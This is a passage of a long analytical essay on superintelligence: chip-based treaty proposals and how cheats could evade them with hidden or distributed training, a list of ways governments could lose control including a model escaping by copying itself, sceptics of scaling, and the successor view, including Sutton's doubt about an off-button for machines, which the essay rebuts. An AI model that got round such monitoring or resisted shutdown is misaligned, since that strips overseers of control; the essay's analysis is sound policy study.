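Scher and colleagues argue that a ban in one country would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition, attract other states with security guarantees and access to computing power, and put sanctions on those that refuse. If sanctions failed, members could disrupt a forbidden project by other means. The ban might last for decades, until researchers had a long record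 of success in making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Pause Button" that would rely more on the chips themselves. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, or need a digital licence that expires unless an authority renews it. Ansari's 2026 study rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware by how close each is to working, and so offers a test of the two treaty proposals.

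| | Threshold | Enforcement | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP as an example; experts would revise it | Limits built into chips, licences, export and production controls, fines | A global register, location checks after sale, seizure of illicit chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; monitoring from 10^22 | Inspections, research bans, export controls, sanctions, disruption as a last resort | Governments find them and move clusters above the 16-chip limit to monitored sites |
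| Ansari | None of its own | Inspections and export controls work now; off-switches inside chips need more research | Inspectors can count them; existing counters inside chips could help but are easy to tamper with |

Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least developed. He cites an estimate that chips able to count and report their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when his study appeared in April 2026, the chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. This is a bigger problem for the Pause Button than for MIRI's draft, which could start earlier with inspectors, though finding every large cluster that companies and armies already own would be an enormous job.

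Chips with built-in controls could be useful without being tamper-proof. Ansari notes that a government laboratory could alter a chip's circuits with a beam of charged particles, but that doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. He recommends a design in which tampering leaves traces, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle. He worries more that a government might corrupt the design or the factory to put a secret weakness in every chip.

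### Secret sites, smuggling and scattered training

A government might sign a treaty and then build a hidden data centre. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching the world for suspicious buildings. A hidden data centre is useless without chips, and inspectors would notice if a large shipment failed to arrive.

This works less well for chips that companies sold before the treaty began. Smuggled chips may leave no official record, and governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips at military sites. As Scher and colleagues point out, each side will assume that the other is hiding some. Adding new, monitored chips does not help, because the risk depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

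At the speed assumed above, a cheat would need about 16,000 H100s to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, in six months. The chips would cost roughly $500 million, so only a state or a very rich company could afford them. Ansari cites an assessment that illegal diversion of AI chips has been fairly small, though smugglers would have more reason to try if a treaty made the chips scarce.

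The cheat could split the 16,000 chips into a thousand groups of 16, each within the limit for unmonitored sites. Training across distant sites is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging results, but the methods are improving. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to spot. It is still unclear whether these methods can keep up with the best systems.

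In April 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a post that considers whether hidden training of this kind could undermine a worldwide pause. Barnett describes several possible responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the 16-chip limit, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for hidden training. Lowering the limit would require inspecting many more places, and a competent cheater might disguise the traffic. Intelligence agencies might do better, since a thousand secret sites need many buyers, landlords and technicians, any of whom could reveal the operation.

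These arguments are good evidence that governments could catch a large project today, but much weaker evidence that they could do so in the future, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally able systems with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three years to give the same protection.

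### The price in surveillance

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. Their treaty would ban work that makes general AI systems more capable or helps people evade inspection. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, and would check on these people through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. They say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative.

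This brings back part of Joy's proposal and part of Kurzweil's objection to it. Controlling chips seemed attractive because it did not require controlling ideas, but it needs some control of ideas to keep working for long. Watching 10,000 specialists is still a much smaller task than watching everyone with a computer, and governments already restrict some nuclear research. But if the ban on research failed, ordinary home computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all of them and say that trying would not be morally desirable.

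Supporters of chip limits accept that a government could abuse a register of chips or a list of researchers. They reply that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't justify the surveillance to someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away.

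Controls inside chips raise a different political problem. Most countries import their AI chips, and Ansari expects them to object if the United States or a few other producers could switch those chips off remotely. Several governments could share control of the switch so that none could use it alone, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

### The Closing Window

*The Closing Window* (August 2026), by Barnett of the same MIRI team, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett uses the team's treaty as his model.

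Three of them concern hardware:

- Governments could lose track of existing chips through smuggling, hidden stockpiles or countries that refuse to cooperate. Barnett rates this as difficult to reverse.
- Chip-making could spread to many more factories, which would also be difficult to reverse. He thinks new chips are easier to track than those already sold.
- Owners could learn to deceive the systems that monitor their chips. This is reversible, though inspectors might have to demand full access to the work or have the chips switched off.

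Four would make a compute threshold useless even if inspectors could find the chips:

- Training across many small sites could become practical, which would be difficult to reverse.
- Better methods could bring dangerous systems below the threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year, and he rates this progress as almost impossible to undo, since people cannot unlearn a method.
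- Someone could invent a completely different and much cheaper way to build AI, or find that existing models become dangerous when they calculate for longer. This too is almost impossible to reverse.
- Bans on research could fail, perhaps because researchers move to countries that will not monitor them. Barnett calls this difficult to reverse.

Three more concern what he calls catastrophically dangerous models, and he rates all of them as almost impossible to reverse. He uses the term for systems that could cause a catastrophe or greatly help someone build a system that could, and for systems that people could modify to do either.

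- A developer could train such a model. Even if the developer deleted it, other countries could not be sure that no copy remained. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines.
- Someone could publish or steal the model. Anyone with a copy and a few chips could then run it, and chip limits designed to stop training would not help.
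- A model could escape human control by copying itself to new computers. Barnett cites a study by the research organisation RAND of extreme responses, including shutting down the internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Even these might fail.

The remaining five are political:

- People could come to depend on AI at work, in the armed forces and in their private lives, or simply like it too much to accept limits. This would be difficult to reverse.
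- AI companies could become powerful enough to block a ban. Barnett rates this as reversible.
- Governments could refuse inspections by their rivals, also reversible. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites while deeply distrusting each other.
- Governments could lack the will to punish cheats, which is reversible if they become frightened enough.
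- AI development could spread to more countries, the world could become less clearly divided between American and Chinese allies, or the two powers could go to war. Changes of this kind would be difficult to reverse.

These dangers can make one another worse. A few thousand missing chips matter little while dangerous training takes a hundred thousand, but a great deal once better methods have reduced that number to a thousand. If finding them then required inspecting every office and university, governments would be more likely to refuse, and a treaty could fail even if no one broke it at the start.

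Barnett's position is a conditional version of step 3, the claim that attempts at prevention fail. He thinks governments can prevent superintelligence now, but not indefinitely. He and Vinge agree that a ban fails once dangerous machines become cheap enough, but they disagree about whether people can delay this. Barnett's answer depends heavily on the ban on research.

He recommends steps that stop short of a ban. Governments should find out where the chips are, keep chip-making in a few places, and pay for research on monitoring. They should also require companies to report what their systems can do, and the United States and China should start exchanging information. Small customers could rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips, so that the hardware stays where inspectors can find it.

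Barnett admits that nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He concludes that governments should act early, since they may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. But his claim is hard to test for the same reason, because it may already be too late to act, or governments may still have decades. The steps he recommends would be wasted in the first case and early in the second, but they cost far less than a ban.

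## The case that more computing power will not produce them

Limits on chips make sense only if enough of them together would be dangerous. Some sceptics dispute this by rejecting step 2 of the argument, the claim that enough computing power, together with software that people can find, yields superintelligence. A few think no computer could ever be enough, but most of those writing today think only that current methods will fall short.

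### Vinge's ways out

Vinge thought the Singularity would happen if it could, but he listed reasons why it might be impossible. Two came from the philosopher John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who had both argued against thinking machines.

Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of rules for answering Chinese messages. This person could write replies that pass for a Chinese speaker's without understanding a word. Searle concluded that computers, which also follow rules for handling symbols, don't understand anything either. He may be right, but this would not rule out a superintelligence, because the replies are just as good either way. A machine that designed better weapons than any engineer would be dangerous whether or not it understood them.

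Penrose's argument would defeat step 2 if it worked. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a computer could follow leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argues that a mathematician can still see that such a statement is true, so the brain must do something that no computer can. But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules a brain follows. People also contradict themselves, which suggests that a brain's rules would not be consistent.

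Vinge described a 1992 workshop, "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", whose participants generally agreed that minds could exist in something other than living tissue. Their agreement is not surprising given the workshop's title. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch similarly said he knew of no principle that would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than any living person. He also called it embarrassing that scientists don't know what they mean by "intelligence", which makes it hard to say how far away such a machine is.

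The other two ways Vinge thought the Singularity might not happen concerned hardware. Neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, or chips might stop improving. His 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* described how software failures could stop hardware from improving. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", programmers never learn to use the extra power of new chips, and their largest projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop wanting faster chips, so manufacturers stop developing them, even though the laws of physics would allow further progress. Vinge still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future.

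### Whether intelligence is a single scale

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of superintelligence. He argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence, unlike loudness, has no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but this does not rank squirrels above people in intelligence. Kelly expects engineers to build many kinds of artificial mind, each with its own strengths. He doubts that any one of them will do everything better than people, because designers have to give up some abilities to improve others. He points out that machines as a group can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

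However, a machine could be superintelligent even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. One athlete can beat another at all ten events of the decathlon, whether or not anyone agrees on how to combine the scores. Similarly, a machine could be better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Kelly's point about trade-offs is more serious, but it applies better to physical machines than to computers. A digger can't turn into a sewing machine, but the same computer can play chess and translate letters.

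Kelly also criticises what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells' own processes. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure cancer within hours. It also suggests that Good's intelligence explosion would slow down wherever better machines required new factories or long experiments, but a slow rise past human ability would still satisfy step 2.

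### The sceptics of 2026

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, objects to relying on large language models. These are the systems behind today's chatbots, and they learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. He gave the latest version of his argument in an interview covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that comes to at most 90 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two million bytes a second:

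16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes.

A small child has therefore taken in about as much data through its eyes as the largest language models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. In February he had compared the same amount of data to about half an hour of uploads to YouTube, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

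Counting bytes is a crude way to compare the two. Much of what a child sees is the same room from a slightly different angle, and children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason. Even if LeCun is right about text, a company could train its models on video as well, which would take more computing power.

LeCun's deeper objection is that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions. He gives an example in 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, an article on a Chinese-language financial news site. Asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many language models recommend walking because it is so close, even though the car has to get there too. LeCun wants to replace them with a "world model", which would predict the consequences of actions in outline, much as someone who pushes an open bottle of water knows that it may fall over without predicting the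 path of every drop.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language had turned out to be easy for machines but the real world had not. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), his evidence was that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice. LeCun has a financial interest in this dispute, since his company has raised $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. But he has also made a testable forecast that the need for a new approach will be obvious to everyone by early 2027, though he does not promise that anyone will have found one by then.

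The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit models of the world, written in symbols. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which kept compact notes on the objects and rules of the puzzles it was solving. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus called the system a genuine advance and felt vindicated. He thinks the main question is how reliably Astra can build such models outside puzzles, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

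Marcus complains that OpenAI has not explained how Astra works, and the explanation matters for step 2. If OpenAI's engineers designed the note-taking, Marcus was right that AI needed a new idea as well as more computing power. If Astra learned to take notes through large amounts of ordinary training, the case for computing power becomes stronger.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both the enthusiasts and the people who fear catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures. Their view does not depend on AI failing to improve. Some readers came round to it because GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, but in *A guide to understanding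 AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might not have understood it. Narayanan also told Mounk, in the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics.

Narayanan's July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* gives the latest version of their position. He says that factories took 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and retrain the workers. He expects companies to need decades to reorganise around AI too, "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

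That condition is a large concession, because Good's whole argument was about machines that improve themselves. Slow adoption also offers limited protection against a superintelligence. A company might need decades to reorganise its accounts department around one, but a dangerous machine could cause harm from the laboratory where its builders first switched it on.

Narayanan makes a separate argument about step 2 in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He says that computers reason well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete and a program can tell at once who has won, but that law and scientific research are open-ended. A machine can't learn law through millions of practice attempts, as it can chess, because it can't find out immediately which legal arguments are good. In medicine, it is also limited by what doctors have discovered so far. He suspects that superhuman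 reasoning in such fields is a myth, because the obstacles that limit people would limit machines too.

### What a scaling law predicts

When Kelly asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, he found exponential growth only in spending and computing power. Kurzweil told him that AI improves one level at a time, and that each new level takes an exponential increase in computing power and complexity.

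A scaling law expresses this kind of relationship as a formula. Researchers train models of different sizes, measure their errors and fit a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

error = *k* × *C*^(−0.05),

where *C* is the computing power used for training, in FLOP, and *k* is a constant. "Error" measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen before. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, so the error falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. To halve the error, a company would need 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power.

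Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found roughly this relationship in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat one with 280 billion that took about the same computing power to train, because Chinchilla was trained on more text. So even when companies relied most heavily on scale, they could gain a lot by using the same computing power better.

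An 11% improvement is small, but a small fall in error can make a large difference to what a model can do. Suppose a calculation has twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish correctly only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who looked only at finished calculations would think the model had suddenly learned arithmetic. The formula does not predict which abilities will appear this way, or whether better prediction of text will ever lead to superintelligence.

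It also leaves out two methods that have driven much of the progress since 2024. The first is training that rewards correct results. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and so fits Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains. The second is longer reasoning, in which the finished model works through a problem at length before it answers. Its owner therefore pays for more computing power each time someone asks a question.

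The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, said in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that these methods improved quickly because companies had spent so little on them before. If a company spends 1% of its training budget on rewarding correct results, it can increase that spending a hundredfold and only double the total. A second hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about fifty. Ord's argument is persuasive about the cost of repeating the recent gains with the same methods, but it cannot rule out another method that starts cheap, as these two did.

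### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the highest score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

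Epoch has also estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Each time computing power has grown by the same factor, scores have therefore risen by a roughly constant number of points, much as Kurzweil described. But the points have no natural size. In chess, a 400-point rating lead means odds of about ten to one, so a player whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially when measured by the odds. Whether AI is improving exponentially also depends partly on the scale used.

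The faster growth since 2024 began at about the time companies started training models to reason at length, so extra computing power in ordinary training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The clearest example is GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5, released only six months earlier. Yet Epoch AI (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, estimated that GPT-5 took less computing power to train. OpenAI apparently got more for its money by using a smaller model and spending more on the later stages of training, including rewarding the model for correct results.

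This counts against the idea that ability depends only on the size of the training run, but it does not show that size no longer matters. Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more computing power again. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units and that another 400,000 processors are on the way (Diario TI, *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la*, 2026). Huang sells the processors, so he has a reason to give them the credit.

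Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out for themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in one with features designed by OpenAI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra used about half as many actions per level as human players.

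The two scores differ because of the software around the model, which controls what information is kept from one move to the next. OpenAI's version lets Astra keep more of its earlier work. Both scores are correct, but the lower one is better for comparing Astra with rivals because it comes from a setup that is the same for all models. The gap also shows how much a model's ability can depend on software unrelated to the size of its training run.

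The foundation does not consider even a perfect score proof of general intelligence. Its puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, so the same action always has the same effect, which is not guaranteed in a new job or a lawsuit. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten conditions for general intelligence that cover more than puzzles. Marcus thinks Astra might meet one or two of them.

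Longer reasoning has made AI test scores harder to interpret. A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the testers stopped paying for more reasoning. Noam Brown, a vice-president for research at OpenAI, told a symposium in Seoul that companies should publish the money, time and number of tokens behind each result. He also said that nobody really knows the limits of AI systems that work for long periods (김, 2026, *오픈AI 노엄 브라운 "지금 AI 평가는 틀렸다"…한국에 던진 경고*).

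An average can also hide unreliability. A system that does a task correctly nine times out of ten may be very useful for writing drafts but useless for paying bills. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed in February 2026 that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

Research on AI is an especially important test, because Good's explosion requires machines that can do it. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from two case studies from the summer of 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can't yet do open-ended AI research. In these studies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers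 rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often agents would fail, and newer models may do better. But the results suggest that running experiments is easier for a machine than judging what they show.

### How the forecasts of 1993 turned out

Moravec and Vinge gave dates, so their forecasts can be scored.

| Forecast in 1993 | Expected date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One supercomputer matches Moravec's estimate for the brain | About 2020, at his rate of progress | Happened in 2002 |
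| General-purpose robots that could clean a house | 2000–2010 | Not yet |
| Robots that learn on the job and may form the world's largest industry | 2010–2020 | Not yet |
| Robots that understand language and reason about everyday life | 2030–2040 | Software without a body does much of this already |
| Vinge's greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Not yet, with about four years left |

Hardware reached the brain's estimated computing power early. In 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator passed Moravec's estimate of ten trillion calculations a second. A single H100 chip now performs about 40 times that many, and matching even de Garis's higher estimate of 10^16 calculations a second takes only 25 of these chips.

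Vinge's minority could still be right that neurons might do far more, but even then the brain's computing power would no longer be out of reach. The fastest computers of 1992 did between ten and a hundred billion calculations a second, so a brain ten billion times as powerful would do 10^20 to 10^21. Matching that would take 250,000 to 2.5 million H100s, and the number of processors Huang describes is already within that range.

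Hardware also did not level off in the way Vinge feared. Ordinary processors stopped getting much faster at single calculations in the mid-2000s, but engineers kept improving chips that do thousands at once, which turned out to be what AI needed. Customers want more of these chips every year, the opposite of what happens in the Age of Failed Dreams.

Moravec expected robots to clean houses decades before they could discuss cleaning, but conversation came first. Today a chatbot can plan the housework, explain the chemistry of bleach and write a program to share out the chores, but it can't do the physical work.

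This is odd, because Moravec had already observed that reasoning is easier for computers than seeing and moving. He mentioned a computer that could play chess at grandmaster level while robots had trouble moving the pieces. If he had extended that observation into the future, he would have got the order right.

Epoch AI has defended his explanation that evolution had much longer to perfect the skills animals need to survive. Narayanan is unconvinced, because he says nobody has tested the supposed rule on a fair sample of tasks. He argues that researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes it look as if computers always find easy what people find hard.

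The supply of data offers a simpler explanation. People had already put trillions of words on the internet, but nobody had recorded what it feels like to fold shirts on anything like that scale. At the Seoul symposium, Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that training a completely general robot would take enormous amounts of data. She wants to combine such training with older methods that need fewer examples. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects the present approach to fail at skilled handwork, even though investors are spending hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of dollars on it.

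Such forecasts have been wrong before. Computer vision was once a standard example of a problem that was hopelessly hard for machines, but in 2012 and 2013 they suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the necessary ideas in the 1980s but needed graphics chips to use them. He tells the story to show how hard it is to predict breakthroughs, but it is also some of the best evidence for step 2, because better hardware made older ideas practical.

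Vinge was largely right to expect the software to lag behind the hardware. Machines that could hold a general conversation came about twenty years after supercomputers passed Moravec's figure for the brain. It may not be clear until the end of 2030 whether Vinge was also right about superintelligence.

### What is left of step 2

Step 2 can mean that larger versions of today's language models will become superintelligent. The evidence for this is weak. Companies have made much of their recent progress by changing how they train and use models, and the results are best where a program can check the answers. Nobody has shown that the same methods will make machines better than people at running a company or choosing a research problem.

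But the argument depends only on a weaker claim, that people will eventually find software which turns enough computing power into superintelligence. The sceptics of 2026 have done little to refute this. LeCun is trying to build human-level AI by a different method. Marcus thinks one of the missing pieces has begun to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what will follow the decades they describe.

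If LeCun is right, limits on chips could become less useful. One recent world model of the kind he favours has only 15 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla, and succeeded 96% of the time in tests that included pushing a block into position. It is far from superintelligent, and a larger version might need as many chips as any language model. But if superintelligence depends on a new idea, the person who finds it may already own enough hardware to use it, and a government that counts chips would get no warning. Narayanan, who doubts that superhuman reasoning is possible in open-ended fields, accepts that he could be wrong and that a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

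## The case that replacing humanity would be no loss

On the successor view, it would be acceptable or even good if superintelligent machines replaced people. John Leslie noted that some people want this to happen. The political scientist Charles Rubin called them "extinctionists" in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003). A 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, called them "cheerful apocalyptics".

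The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the essay's author that few people hold this belief, but they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". He had heard AI researchers say that having children makes people too attached to the human species. People hold the successor view for several reasons, which do not all justify the same conclusion.

### Three ways for humanity to end

A language can disappear in three ways. Invaders can kill everyone who speaks it. Parents can choose to bring up their children in another language. Or the language can change a little in each generation, as Latin turned into Italian, without parents and children ever failing to understand each other.

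Humanity could end in three ways. Machines, or people using them, could kill everyone. People could choose to have no more children and leave the world to the machines. Or people could replace parts of their bodies and brains, a few at a time, until their descendants were machines themselves.

Almost everyone agrees that the first would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about the second. Some think extinction is bad only because it harms the people who live through it, so a painless and entirely voluntary extinction would harm nobody. Derek Parfit disagreed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for perhaps a billion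 years.

Parfit's reasoning gives the successor view its best support. If the worst thing about extinction is the loss of that long future, machines that lived well could prevent most of the loss by having the future themselves. Such machines might even count as human under the definition in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), where Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the word for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. People who agree that humanity must not die out may therefore disagree about whether it would be bad for machines to take our place.

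But a good future for the machines would not excuse killing the people alive today. A government that massacred a city's inhabitants could not defend itself by pointing out that the new residents were just as happy.

### Humans as a passing stage

One argument for the successor view is that human bodies and brains have reached their limits. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" world in which our artificial offspring have taken over. Rubin quotes him as resenting the "very insistent drives" that take enormous effort to satisfy and never go away. The biologist Gregory Paul and the AI expert Earl Cox make a similar complaint in *Beyond Humanity*: "First we suffer, then we die."

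Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tried to measure the brain's limits in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a 1994 article in Scientific American. He cited experiments by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, which suggested that people store about two bits of information a second in long-term memory. Someone who learned at this rate for 12 hours a day over 100 years would store

2 bits × 43,200 seconds × 36,500 days ≈ 3.2 billion bits,

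which would fit on a compact disc. The estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, but Minsky was surely right that a brain can hold only so much.

Human limits do not show that anything should replace us. A violin can't play as low as a cello, but that is a reason to add cellos to an orchestra, not to throw away the violins. Rubin points out that although humanity will not last forever, nothing in evolutionary theory obliges us to commit suicide to make way for something more capable. He also doubts that everyone longs for a better mind. He retells a Jewish story in which a pious carter dies and God grants his heartfelt wish to go on being a carter in the World to Come.

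Minsky himself proposed that people gradually replace the parts of their bodies and brains that wear out or hold them back. He argued from things people want, such as longer lives and more time to learn. This is a good reason to let people change themselves if they wish, but no reason to kill them, since the dead would get none of these benefits.

People who want to live longer by changing gradually also need some assurance that they would survive the change. Moravec argued that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that "the rest is jelly". On this view, a person could survive a change of material, as a novel does when a publisher reprints it on new paper.

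Rubin replies that the machine version would think much faster, never forget anything and want different things. He compares the machine and the person to an adult and the baby the adult cannot remember being. The comparison does not help his case much, because most people believe the baby and the adult are the same person, and parents are pleased when their babies grow up.

Moravec himself raises a stronger objection. He admits that competition would force the immortals to keep replacing parts of themselves, until their old memories and interests ended up "at best" in a "dusty archive". He calls transferring a mind to a machine only a temporary defence against the worst aspects of death. Anyone who accepts the offer hoping to live forever will therefore be disappointed, although a few extra centuries may still be worth having.

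Making a copy is also different from changing gradually. If a clinic scanned a healthy man's brain and started a machine with the same memories, the man would still be sitting in the chair, and he would not agree that the clinic could now kill him without harming him.

### Machines as our children

Minsky answered the question in his article's title with "Yes, but they will be our children." Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, makes a similar comparison. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year that people can choose to be horrified by intelligent machines or to regard them as offspring and celebrate their achievements. According to extracts on Slashdot, he also asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

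No decent parent would want such a button, but parents do stop their children from hitting other people, and the police can lock up dangerous adults. The comparison with children therefore supports some control over machines, at least until people have good reason to trust them. Patel told Sutton that parents should teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, without planning their whole careers. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel said he didn't think so, but that people could still give their children a good education. He was right, since parents who disagree about religion still teach their children not to start fires.

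Children normally take over from their parents when the parents grow old, and many legal systems forbid murderers to inherit from their victims. Calling machines our heirs may be a reason to leave them something, but it gives them no right to kill us to inherit sooner. Nor is it a reason for people to stop having human children, any more than having a daughter is a reason not to have a son.

Another difficulty is the word "our", since a few companies would build the machines and most of the eight billion people replaced would have had no say. De Garis attributes this objection to his Terrans, who call the Cosmists "supremely selfish" for wanting to build machines that would risk everyone's lives as well as their own.

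Moravec expected the machines to treat us as parents. Rubin asks why they would not treat us as "prey", since human morality developed to suit human nature, which the machines would not share. But he also argues that we cannot understand what such beings would want, so hostility is as hard to predict as kindness. The comparison to parents still fails, because most people can expect some affection from their children as a result of human families having evolved to care for one another, and machines would have no such history.

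### Whether greater minds matter more

De Garis's Cosmists take what he calls the "big picture" view. They reason that people live for about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars, so human concerns look pathetic beside those of a machine that could explore and reshape it. Cosmists believe that humanity's destiny is to be a "stepping stone" to a higher form of being. For many of them, this belief would be a kind of science-based religion. De Garis says he is highly ambivalent, awed by what the machines could become and horrified by the war he expects over them.

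He does not say that greater minds have greater moral worth, but the Cosmists need a principle like that. Otherwise, the size of the universe and the shortness of human life have no bearing on who should live in it.

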